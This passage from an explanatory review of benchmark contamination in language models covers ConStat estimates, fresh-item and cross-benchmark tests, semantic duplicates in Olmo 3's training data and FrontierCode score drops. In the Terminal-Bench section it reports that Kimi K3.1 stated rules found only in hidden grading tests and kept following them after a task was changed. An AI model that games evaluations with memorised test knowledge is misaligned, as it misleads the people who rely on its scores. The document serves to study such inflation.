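The estimates also agreed well in size with the "true" effect (r² = 0.94), which Dekoninck and colleagues defined as the gap between a model's scores on the half of the benchmark it had trained on and the other half. This definition leaves out any gain that spread to the untrained half. On GSM8K, training mostly lowered scores on the untrained half instead. With the standard settings, Llama-2-7B scored 92.1% on the trained half, and the true effect was 79.4 points, so it must have scored 12.7% on the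 other half. Before training, it had scored 22.7% on the whole benchmark. The leaked items thus raised its score by about 69 points, and the other 10 points of the "true" effect came from training making it worse at unseen problems.

ConStat overestimated the true effect for 17 of the 18 models trained on GSM8K, and its estimates were 3.6 points too high on average across all 18. The models may have learned something about GSM8K's style that helped on the untrained half but not on GPT-4 Turbo's imitations. If so, the generated items came from a slightly different distribution, and the estimates include a little benchmark-specific inflation.

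### Findings on models from 2024

The table shows the main sample-specific results for widely used models. Dekoninck and colleagues first tested each reference model against the others and adjusted for the number of tests. They then tested more model families, including Yi and StableLM, and reported results with a p-value below 0.01.

| Model | Benchmark | Score (%) | Estimated inflation (points) | 95% lower bound (points) |
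|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 39.0 | 8.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | ARC-Challenge | 69.0 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| Yi-34B | HellaSwag | 86.2 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| Yi-34B | ARC-Challenge | 64.0 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| StableLM-2-12B | ARC-Challenge | 59.5 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2-70B, instruction-tuned | HellaSwag | 85.6 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 83.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | HellaSwag | 86.5 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

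None of the reference models showed significant syntax-specific contamination. A tester who had only reworded the items would therefore have cleared all of them.

A result for Qwen-1.5-4B is less convincing. ConStat estimated 5.4 points of inflation on GSM8K, but the model scored only 6.5%, while the smaller Qwen-1.5-1.8B scored 31.2%. The larger model probably answered in the wrong format, and may have done so more often on one set than the other.

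GSM1k provides a check on the GSM8K estimates because both groups tested some of the same models. Figures in the next table are in percentage points. A negative number means the model did better on the new items, or better than expected.

| Model | Drop on GSM1k, usual prompt | Drop on GSM1k, other prompt | ConStat estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.7 | 1.1 | 8.3 |
| Phi-2 | 6.3 | 3.4 | −0.3 |
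| Llama-3-8B | 5.4 | 1.3 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.1 | −3.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1.4 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | −1.1 | 0.5 | 2.8 |

The two methods agree on little besides Llama-3-8B with the usual prompt. Noise can account for much of the disagreement, because the standard error is up to about 2 points for a GSM1k drop and often 2.5 to 3 points for a ConStat estimate. A single model's estimate is therefore uncertain by several points, even when its p-value is small.

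Generator bias may explain the result for Phi-2. On the generated versions of ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU, Phi-2 and Phi-3-mini scored 5 to 8 points higher than their original scores predicted. Microsoft trained the Phi models partly on text written by larger language models, so questions written by GPT-4 Turbo may suit them unusually well. Such an advantage could cancel out 5 points of real inflation, so the test would show none. The bias can also make other models look slightly more inflated, because Phi models were among the reference models. If they do unusually well on the generated items, they lower the original score that H predicts from a given reference score.

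Contaminated reference models, by contrast, score high on the original benchmark, which raises the expected score and hides inflation in the model under test. Dekoninck and colleagues removed Mistral-7B from the reference set for this reason but kept Llama-3-70B and Llama-2-70B, accepting a less sensitive test to get fewer false positives.

The test also often misses small gaps. On GSM8K, the 95% lower bound was usually 4 to 5 points below the estimate, so the test has only about an even chance of detecting real inflation of that size. In the validation, it missed only one contaminated model, a lightly trained Phi-2 with a true effect of 6.5 points and an estimate of 2.3.

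### Whether a drop on reworded items shows memorisation

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) had GPT-4o write a paraphrase of each of 100 MMLU questions and an indirect version that replaced the names of key people or things with descriptions. Across six models, average accuracy fell by 5.1 points on the paraphrases and 7.0 points on the indirect versions. Reddy and Karmakar take this as evidence that much of the models' MMLU performance depends on familiar wording.

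The result has simpler explanations. An indirect description makes a question harder for anyone, because it adds the step of working out who or what the question is about. Reddy and Karmakar did not correct for this added difficulty, for example by testing models too old to have seen MMLU. The results for individual models are also erratic. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B lost more than 13 points on the paraphrases, but GPT-4o, which had written them, gained 8.9. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored 29% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Reddy and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual form of memorisation, but a fault in reading its answers is more likely. Their averages also disagree. The drop on indirect questions is 7.0 points when averaged by model and 11.5 when averaged by subject, though both should cover the same answers.

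They also argue that accuracy fell most in the subjects whose questions were easiest to find online. Law and ethics had the largest drops, at 19.8 points each. In their web search, however, science and technical subjects had the most matches and the humanities, which include ethics, had the fewest.

Clean models can show a large drop on reworded items, so a drop is evidence of memorised wording only if it exceeds what clean models show on the same rewording. Opoku and Banahene describe Xiao and Cheng's reanalysis of answers released by Dekoninck and colleagues. On HellaSwag, clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, presumably because the rewording disturbed the short continuations that models have to choose among. After subtracting a clean model's drop, Xiao and Cheng found a drop of 18.7 points for models trained on the test items and almost none for models trained only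 on the official training sets. Models trained on paraphrased test items did relatively better on paraphrases than on the originals.

Opoku and Banahene estimate the clean gap in another way, with control items instead of reference models. They write private items, reword them by the same method and measure how much the rewording alone changes the model's score. Let the observed gap on the benchmark lie between L and U, and the control gap between L_C and U_C. If the rewording affects the benchmark and the control items equally to within ρ points, the inflation lies between

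L − U_C − ρ and U − L_C + ρ.

If the observed gap is between 2 and 10 points, the control gap is between −1 and 4, and ρ is 2, then the inflation is between −4 and 13 points. The observed gap on the benchmark is therefore compatible with no inflation. Nobody can measure ρ, so Opoku and Banahene report the result for a range of values.

An audit of five open models on 200 items each from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge found no sign of an advantage from exposure. For four of the ten pairs of model and benchmark, the upper limit on that advantage was about 5 points or less. But the audit's rule for declaring a model contaminated is cautious, and in simulations it detected a 10-point advantage only 5% to 11% of the time.

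They also measured how much inflation a rewording test misses. They fine-tuned four models on data that included the original wording of 100 items. Accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording and by 19 points on paraphrases that were not in the data. A rewording test detects only the 6-point difference, so it misses about 76% of the inflation (95% interval 50% to 113%). If it missed the same share in the audited models, an upper limit of 5 points from the test would allow about 21 points of total inflation. The share probably varies with how a model was exposed to the items, but at any value in that interval, finding no drop on reworded items is weak evidence that a score will hold on fresh ones.

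### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Qwen models improved at mathematics even when trained with random rewards, which prompted Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) to test for contamination in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. The model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, despite seeing only part of each question. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench problems published after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none and answered 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that the model had trained on MATH-500 problems, but it does not measure how far its score on the complete problems was inflated.

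Wu and colleagues then wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that generates new arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily in reinforcement learning on 5-step and 10-step expressions when the rewards were correct, but not reliably when they were random. Random rewards had considerably raised its accuracy on MATH-500, and they conclude that those rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

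RandomCalculation's items are certainly unseen, but they don't come from MATH-500's distribution. A long chain of arithmetic needs different skills from a competition problem, and its answer is often a long decimal. Wu and colleagues had to give partial credit for near misses because the model almost never got an exact answer. Random rewards might therefore fail on RandomCalculation for reasons unrelated to leaked items. Much of the improvement on MATH-500 also had a more ordinary cause, since it only brought the model up to the score it already reached without its chat formatting. Testing the same training on new competition problems would separate these explanations better.

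For current models, the closest thing to a fresh-item test is the comparison of DeepSWE with MaxxBench in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, but that comparison doesn't correct for difficulty. Using one of its two models as a reference for the other would help little, because their drops differ by only 2.5 points, which is too small a difference to detect with 89 tasks.

Altered tasks are more informative when a memorised answer would produce a recognisable mistake. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes such a test, which Schaeffer and Räuker ran on Terminal-Bench. In this benchmark, a model carries out tasks at a command line and is graded by tests it cannot see. In 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 stated rules that exist only in the hidden tests, which its predecessor never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model kept following the old rule. Greater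 difficulty would not explain that particular error. In a replication, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on one. Some of these may be good guesses. In one example, from a separate probe that asked the model to list its instructions, it gave the vocal ranges for a four-part chorale, which can be found in any harmony textbook. The results show that the model knew some of the tests, but not how many points this added to its score.

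Knowing that a model can recite most of a benchmark is not enough to determine how much its score is inflated. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K's items with their answers. It scores 91.2% on the benchmark, and 17.2% if every reproduced item counts as wrong. The 17.2 points come from the 19.9% of items it did not reproduce, so it solved about 86% of those, compared with 92% of the items it did reproduce. This 6-point difference does not measure the sample-specific gap, because the model may also have trained on the items it did not reproduce.

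## Tests for whether a score holds on other benchmarks of the same skill

A model that has learned a benchmark's style of question does as well on fresh items as on the original ones, so a fresh-item test cannot detect this kind of contamination. A cross-benchmark test compares the model's score on the original benchmark (a) with its difficulty-adjusted score on another benchmark of the same skill (c). If a is clearly higher than c, part of the model's advantage is specific to the original benchmark.

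For a finished model, Dekoninck and colleagues make the adjustment with ConStat, using reference models that have taken both benchmarks. An experimenter who controls the training can instead test one model before and after it. If the model's score goes from a₀ to a₁ on the original benchmark and from c₀ to c₁ on the other, the part of the gain that does not carry over is

(a₁ − a₀) − (c₁ − c₀).

This removes any constant difference in difficulty between the benchmarks without using reference models, but it assumes that a one-point difference in score reflects about the same difference in skill on both.

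### Choosing the other benchmark

The other benchmark, or control, should test the same skill with questions from a different source. HumanEval is a reasonable control for MBPP, since both ask for short Python functions. Spiesberger and colleagues used that pair, but they also used ARC-Challenge as a control for ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid from clues. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, so a model could become much better at logic puzzles of every kind without scoring higher on it.

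The answer format should match as well. If the model can write out its reasoning on one benchmark but must answer immediately on the other, the gap between its scores partly measures how much it depends on written reasoning. Dekoninck and colleagues used SciQ, another set of science questions, as the control for ARC-Challenge. For HellaSwag they used LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage instead of choosing between endings, so a gap there is harder to interpret.

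Models also need to score well above chance on the control. Suppose that guessing earns a score of g and that the model can really solve a share k of the items. Its expected score is

g + (1 − g)k.

On TrueDetective, the control for MuSR, guessing gives a score (g) of about 24%. Olmo 3 scored 28.3%, so the share of puzzles it could solve without guessing (k) was about 6%. If training had doubled k, the score would have risen by only about 4 points, which is less than the 4.7-point standard error of the difference between two such scores. A flat score on TrueDetective is therefore consistent with a large improvement. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend a control on which the model scores well above chance. A control on which every model scores near 100% is also unsuitable, because it leaves no room for a gain.

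A control can be contaminated too. If the model has memorised the control's items or been trained on questions in the same style, c is too high, and the gap shrinks or disappears. A tester who tries several controls and reports the one with the largest gap will find contamination too often, so it is best to choose the control before seeing any scores.

A tester can check a control by running the same comparison on many models that nobody suspects of contamination. If the control is good, the gaps for these models should be close to zero. If they scatter by 20 points in both directions, a 20-point gap for a suspected model is weak evidence of contamination.

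### ConStat's findings on models from 2024

Dekoninck and colleagues tested for benchmark-specific contamination on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, but had no control for MMLU. The table compares their two kinds of estimate for GSM8K, in percentage points. A negative number means the model scored lower on GSM8K than its score on the comparison set predicted.

| Model | GSM8K score (%) | Estimate from generated fresh items | Estimate from MathQA |
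|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 58.9 | −0.3 | 39.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 76.7 | −3.4 | 19.3 |
| Phi-3-medium | 86.4 | 0.8 | 21.1 |
| InternLM-2-Math-7B | 72.9 | −0.9 | 39.4 |
| InternLM-2-Math-Base-7B | 35.6 | 5.5 | −7.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.0 | 8.3 | −7.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.4 | 5.5 | −17.5 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B, instruction-tuned | 50.8 | −2.6 | −15.8 |
| Experiment26-7B | 74.5 | 7.6 | 29.7 |

The two columns often disagree. Phi-2 passes the fresh-item test but has one of the largest gaps on the cross-benchmark test. Mistral-7B fails the fresh-item test and is the clearest case of sample-specific contamination on GSM8K among the reference models, yet a tester with only MathQA would have cleared it. The MathQA estimates are also less precise. For Mistral-7B, the 95% lower bound is 10 points below the estimate on MathQA, compared with 4 points on the fresh-item test.

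The three leaderboard models, which include Experiment26-7B, have an estimated benchmark-specific inflation of 29 to 30 points on GSM8K, about 22 on ARC-Challenge and 12 to 13 on HellaSwag. Fresh items account for only about 7 of the points on GSM8K and none on the other two benchmarks. Most of the inflation therefore looks benchmark-specific.

The leaderboard included GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag but none of their controls. The gaps are what one would expect if people had built and selected models for their leaderboard scores. But the three models' scores are within 0.2 points of one another on all four benchmarks, so the models are probably closely related and should not count as three separate pieces of evidence. The ARC-Challenge result also depends on SciQ, an erratic control. Across the models tested, estimates from SciQ range from −19 points for a small InternLM model to 22 for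 the leaderboard models.

### Why the Phi result may be an artefact

The 95% lower bound on Phi-2's gap is 31 points, so chance in which items and reference models were chosen cannot explain it. But the two benchmarks differ in both their problems and their answer format. Models could write out their working on GSM8K but had to answer MathQA in a single token, so they had to do all the arithmetic internally.

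Let s(P, f) be a model's score on problem set P in answer format f. G and M are the problems of GSM8K and MathQA, w stands for written working and t for a single token. The difference between the two scores is

s(G, w) − s(M, t) = [s(G, w) − s(M, w)] + [s(M, w) − s(M, t)].

The first bracket is the effect of changing the problems, and the second is the effect of removing the written working. Only the first concerns benchmark-specific contamination. The reference models also had to answer MathQA in one token, so ConStat's adjustment removes the part of each effect that is typical of them. It does not remove the extra drop in score of a model that depends on written working more than they do.

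Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that Phi-2 and Phi-3-mini are such models, because Microsoft's training emphasised reasoning and both models are small. They give the same explanation for InternLM-2-Math-7B, which its developers trained to solve mathematics problems step by step, and which had a gap of 39.4 points while its base version had none. Five of the six StableLM-2 models also had large gaps, up to 48.8 points for a 3-billion-parameter model. Model size explains the gaps less well. If small models had large gaps because they could not do the arithmetic internally, the gap should shrink as models grow, but it was 19.3 points for Phi-3-mini, 15.0 for Phi-3-small and 21.1 for Phi-3-medium.

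The same pattern would appear if these models had learned GSM8K's style. Training on worked solutions to word problems teaches a model to write out its working, and can also teach it the kinds of problem in GSM8K. The published scores cannot separate the two effects because nobody measured s(M, w), the score on MathQA with written working.

Estimates for other models are another reason not to read the 39.5 points as contamination. On the same pair of benchmarks, Llama-3-8B scored 17.5 points below expectation and the smallest Gemma model 30.6 points below. ConStat ignores negative gaps because it tests only for inflation, but gaps this large show that scores on GSM8K and MathQA can diverge greatly for reasons other than inflation on GSM8K.

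### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

A benchmark's style can enter training data without any leak, since people write similar problems independently. Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 350 million texts from Olmo 3's training data for such material. They used an embedding model to turn each text and each benchmark item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured how closely the lists matched (their cosine similarity) and had a language model judge whether the closest matches were semantic duplicates.

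They found duplicates of every MBPP item, and 76% of the CodeForces problems had a duplicate among their 100 closest matches. The share was 28% when they checked only the closest match, and it would probably have exceeded 76% if they had checked more than 100. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates.

Developers rely on filters that look for matching text, which miss many of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed nine model releases and found that almost all the methods developers disclosed were forms of text matching. Only Google mentioned filtering by meaning, for Gemini 2.5, and it gave no details.

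Many of the duplicates are not duplicates in the everyday sense. The researchers sorted 2,350 of the matching pairs by type:

| Type of duplicate | CodeForces (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same text | 15.3 | 2.2 |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9 | 19.3 |
| Another programming or human language | 1.9 | 8.9 |
| Opposite version of the same problem | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| More general problem | 8.0 | 22.6 |
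| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2 | 42.9 |

For example, one MBPP item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching training example asks for the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, and a standard textbook algorithm solves both. A model that makes this connection has learned some programming. The figures of 100% and 76% therefore reflect how much relevant practice the training data contains, but are a poor estimate of how much of the score is inflated.

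The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's puzzles, with their solutions, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The share was at least 70% for puzzles with grids of 4 × 4 or larger. The model scored 28.4% on ZebraLogic before reinforcement learning and 32.9% after it. Spiesberger and colleagues think the leak probably caused the increase. If so, exposure to half the benchmark added only 4.5 points, unless other parts of the reinforcement learning lowered the score. The increase could also reflect better general reasoning, since the score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous training stage, whose data contained no copies of the puzzles.

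### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on duplicates of half a benchmark. They used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, as the teacher to write out the reasoning for each training problem. The unseen half of the benchmark served as fresh items.

The MuSR items in this experiment were 250 murder mysteries with two suspects each. Each story comes from a logic tree with branches for means, motive, opportunity and suspicious facts, which let the researchers make three kinds of semantic duplicate. For the first, they generated a new story from the same tree. For the second, they first changed one branch that did not affect the answer, and for the third, they changed several such branches. The table gives accuracy in percent.

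| Training | Seen half | Unseen half | TrueDetective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| New story, same tree | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| New story, one branch changed | 85.7 | 86.0 | 28.3 |
| New story, several branches changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| Similar fine-tuning texts, no duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |

All four kinds of duplicate raised accuracy by 20 to 22 points on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that what the model learned extends to reworded items and new items from the same distribution, but no further.

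A fresh-item test would have passed the model trained on exact duplicates. The model had trained on half the benchmark and gained more than 21 points, yet its scores on the two halves differ by only 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 3. The control doesn't change that result, but it helps determine whether passing the model would have been a mistake. If the model had become better at deduction in general, its new score would be a fair measure of that skill. The flat TrueDetective score suggests it had not, but Olmo 3 was too close to chance for that to be strong evidence. General damage from the fine-tuning could also have hidden a gain on the control. However, the model's scores hardly changed on six benchmarks that don't test detective work, including HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, which shows there was no such damage.

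The model probably learned how to solve this type of puzzle, apparently from the teacher's reasoning. Opus 4.5 scores 91.6% on the murder mysteries, and its student reached 87.1% in a shorter version of the experiment. GPT-4.1 mini scores 84.0%, and its student reached 82.5%. A habit of checking each suspect's means, motive and opportunity would help with every story from the same generator, but much less with detective puzzles designed differently.

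The teacher also complicates the comparison with similar texts. Spiesberger and colleagues chose the training texts whose embeddings were closest to the MuSR items, and fine-tuning on them barely changed accuracy. But they describe adding the teacher's reasoning only to the duplicates. If the similar texts kept their original answers, the two groups differed in the quality of the reasoning as well as the problems. Even the closest texts were not very similar to MuSR items, with a maximum cosine similarity of about 0.4, and the researchers found nothing like a MuSR problem in the training data. A better comparison would use detective puzzles from another source, with reasoning by the same teacher.

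Exact duplicates of MBPP items raised scores almost only on the seen half of MBPP, so a fresh-item test would have detected the contamination in that model. Semantic duplicates raised scores on both halves and on HumanEval, the control. The before-and-after formula subtracts the change on HumanEval from the gain on seen items. The result is 16.6 − (−6.1) = 22.7 points for exact duplicates and 8.7 − 11.7 = −3.0 points for semantic ones, so semantic duplicates helped at least as much on HumanEval as on MBPP.

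*Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), another version of the study, suggests that the semantic duplicates were varied enough to force the model to generalise. Each MBPP task had five rewordings and five different solutions, with a comment above each line of code. Such material may teach good programming in addition to MBPP's style. The increase on HumanEval is about two standard errors, so it could be partly due to chance.

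The ZebraLogic results are the hardest to interpret. Fine-tuning on exact duplicates raised accuracy from 36.9% to 48.4% on the seen half and 43.4% on the unseen half. But Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of all the puzzles, so many "unseen" items were not new to it, and fine-tuning may have brought back what it had learned from them. Most kinds of semantic duplicates made little difference, but one lowered accuracy to about 28% on both halves. For that kind, the researchers shuffled the clues, replaced categories such as colours with others such as shapes, and paraphrased the result. They suspect that these changes together took the puzzles too far from the originals. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge stayed flat throughout, but ARC-Challenge does not test logic puzzles, so this does not show that the ZebraLogic gain was shallow.

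### Realistic amounts of duplicate data

A fine-tuning set made up entirely of duplicates is far from normal practice, so Spiesberger and colleagues ran a second experiment with a smaller share of them. They estimated that a single MBPP item has about four semantic duplicates in every 10,000 training examples, and they applied that rate to MuSR. Their clean set had 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. In the contaminated sets, they replaced 500 of these with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items. They trained three base models on each set for ten epochs. The table gives the final gain over the clean run in percentage points.

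| Model | Duplicates | Gain on seen items | Gain on unseen items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Semantic | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Exact | 23.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Semantic | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Exact | 38.8 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Semantic | 15.3 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Exact | 37.7 | 11.7 |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen items by 10 to 11 points in all three models, and each gain was statistically significant. These gains were two thirds to three quarters as large as the gains on seen items, so a fresh-item test would have had to detect a difference of only 3 to 6 points, which is very difficult with 125 items in each half. With exact duplicates, the gain on seen items was 23 to 32 points larger than the gain on unseen items, which a fresh-item test would easily detect. The two Qwen models had memorised nearly all the exact duplicates, scoring 99% and 100% on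 the seen items.

The result for Olmo is weaker than it appears in the table. After five epochs, its clean and contaminated runs scored about the same on unseen items, 57.4% and 56.5%. By the tenth, the contaminated run had risen to 62.4% and the clean run had fallen to 51.0%, so about half of the gap came from the clean run getting worse. The p-values account for variation between items but not between training runs, and a 6-point change within one run suggests that variation between runs could matter.

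The Qwen models are better evidence because their clean runs improved too. Qwen3.5-9B's contaminated run was already 12.6 points ahead on unseen items after five epochs. But Qwen3-8B's contaminated run also improved modestly on TrueDetective, so its gain was perhaps not entirely shallow. All three models started near chance on MuSR. They scored 50% to 55%, and guessing between two suspects gives 50%, so some of the gain may have come from learning to attempt the task. That would matter less for a model that could already do it.

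The dose is realistic for MBPP but not for MuSR, which has no natural duplicates in Olmo 3's data. MBPP's elementary programming exercises are common on the web, whereas long murder mysteries built around a hidden logic tree are rare. The estimated rate is also uncertain. At 4 in 10,000, Olmo 3's 2 million supervised fine-tuning examples would contain about 800 duplicates of each MBPP item. Elsewhere in the study, Spiesberger and colleagues put the number at tens to one hundred across the whole search, though that count may cover only the closest matches they checked. For a benchmark with unusual questions, the natural effect is probably much smaller than 10 points, unless a developer deliberately generates similar data.

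### FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) provides recent scores that readers can use to practise a cross-benchmark comparison. FrontierCode gives a coding agent an issue from a real open-source project and grades whether its solution is good enough for the project to accept. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, open-source maintainers spent 40 hours on each task. In October 2026, Cognition replaced version 1.1 with version 2.0 and published eight models' scores on both versions.

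| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 (%) | FrontierCode 2.0 (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | 24.6 |

The eight models' scores span 11 points on version 1.1 and 28 points on version 2.0. Someone looking for contamination might conclude that six of the models had learned version 1.1's tasks or style, and that their scores on version 2.0 revealed this.

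Version 2.0 is also harder, however. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average. Its tasks come from 55% more projects and include new categories such as security patches. Harder tasks can reveal differences between models that easier tasks could not, even if none of the models is contaminated.

The grading also widens the gaps between models. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a solution scores zero if it fails any "blocking" criterion. Version 2.0 has 43% more of these criteria. Suppose one model has an independent 98% chance of meeting each blocking criterion, and another has a 95% chance. With seven criteria, they pass them all 87% and 70% of the time, a difference of 17 points. With ten criteria, the figures are 82% and 60%, so the difference grows to 22 points without contamination or any change in the models.

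Comparing SWE-2 with other models removes much of the effect of difficulty that they all share. Its score of 23.9% on version 2.0 is just below that of the fifth-ranked of the seven other models. Matching scores by rank, as ConStat does, and interpolating between neighbours gives an expected score of 46.8% on version 1.1. SWE-2 scored 50.0%, so the estimated inflation is 3.2 points. This is well within the noise, because version 1.1 scores cover only 100 tasks and the standard error of a score near 50% could be as high as 5 points. Seven reference models are also too few to fit a reliable curve relating scores on the two versions.

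Cognition created the benchmark and also developed SWE-2, which it built by further training Kimi K3, according to LLM Reference (2026). SWE-2 leads Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0, so the raw lead carried over in full. But leads are generally larger on version 2.0. Gemini 4 Argon's lead over Kimi K3, for example, grows from 3.3 points to 8.6. Relative to that general increase, some of SWE-2's advantage did not carry over. Its training may have suited the smaller changes that version 1.1 requires, which would be a narrow skill and not evidence that Cognition trained on the benchmark's tasks.

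Even a significant excess would not show which kind of contamination was present. Both versions use issues from public projects, and a model may have seen a project's own fix. The reference solution differs from that fix in 80% of tasks in version 2.0, up from 60% in the first version of FrontierCode, so a memorised fix may be less useful. Sample-specific contamination could therefore produce the same drop as a habit that suits only version 1.1. Testing the eight models on new tasks built to the rules of version 1.1 would distinguish these two causes. Regrading the version 2.0 solutions with fewer blocking criteria would show how much of the spread comes from stricter grading.

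## Practice on the kind of task, and whether it is contamination

A model can learn a benchmark's style of question without anyone leaking a question or breaking a rule. A developer who wants a model to answer exam questions will probably train it on exam questions, and the model's MMLU score will rise even if none of them came from MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. The term covers any use of knowledge about evaluation tasks in deciding how to train a model.

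Developers can train on the test task openly or indirectly. The developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo put instruction data (requests paired with good responses) into pretraining, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some pretraining text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the mixtures of text for Gemma and Llama 3 by comparing candidates on benchmarks, which favours text that resembles benchmark tasks even if nobody looks for such text. An earlier summary of *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* limited the term "training on the test task" to the use of task-relevant data in pretraining, which would have left out some of these cases.

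Training on the test task overlaps with benchmark-specific contamination but is not the same thing. If practice makes a model better at multiple choice, comparing two multiple-choice benchmarks will not reveal the advantage, because it helps on both. If practice teaches the underlying skill, the model will have an advantage on any good test of that skill.

### The lead of newer models at equal compute

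Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base (pretrained-only) models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained before November 2023 with models trained after it, because developers' technical reports began to mention task practice in late 2023.

Newer models often also use more computing power, which raises scores by itself. The researchers therefore estimated each model's pretraining compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, measured in FLOPs (arithmetic operations). Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, comes to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOPs. They then fitted the equation

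A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε.

- A is the model's accuracy and C is its pretraining compute.
- r is the accuracy that guessing would give, such as 25% with four options.
- c_e is the logarithm of the compute at which models start to beat guessing. Below that point, the max term is zero.
- α is the gain in accuracy for each further unit of log C.
- N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
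- θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.
- ε is the variation that the other terms leave unexplained.

The estimate of θ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. Both were statistically significant, with standard errors clustered by model family because models in a family share data and methods. Moving the date of the split to September 2023 or January 2024 changed the result little, giving leads of 5.6 to 7.4 points on MMLU and about 15 to 16 on GSM8K.

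Better data, better training methods, leaked test items and practice on the task could all produce such a lead.

### Equal fine-tuning

Outsiders usually can't see how much practice a model has had, but they can give every model more. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data before testing them again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections for GSM8K. They ran each model through the data three times.

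The lead then shrank to about half a point on each benchmark and was no longer significant. Older models had gained far more than newer ones, and some went from chance accuracy to well above it. This is what one would expect if the newer models had already had most of the practice.

To check the method, the researchers created a lead with a known cause. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data, and the copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After both groups received the same further fine-tuning, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

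The fine-tuned older models also resembled the newer ones. A classifier given only compute and GSM8K accuracy could tell newer models from older ones 73.9% of the time. After the older models were fine-tuned, it was right 52.5% of the time, little better than chance.

Splitting the models by training language gave a similar pattern. Models trained on both English and Chinese text led those trained mainly on English by about 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and fine-tuning both groups equally removed that lead too. Recency itself therefore probably doesn't explain the pattern. But the two splits overlap, so the evidence is only partly independent.

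The results do not rule out other causes of the newer models' lead. In a separate analysis, the researchers estimated how much of the lead did not come from task practice: −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The GSM8K estimate is compatible with a lead of up to 6 points from better data or methods.

The newer models' lead may still have reflected real mathematical ability, even though the older models caught up after training on 600,000 mathematics problems. That training may have taught the older models some mathematics, which the newer models could have already learned from similar problems during pretraining.

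### Separating the format from memorised questions

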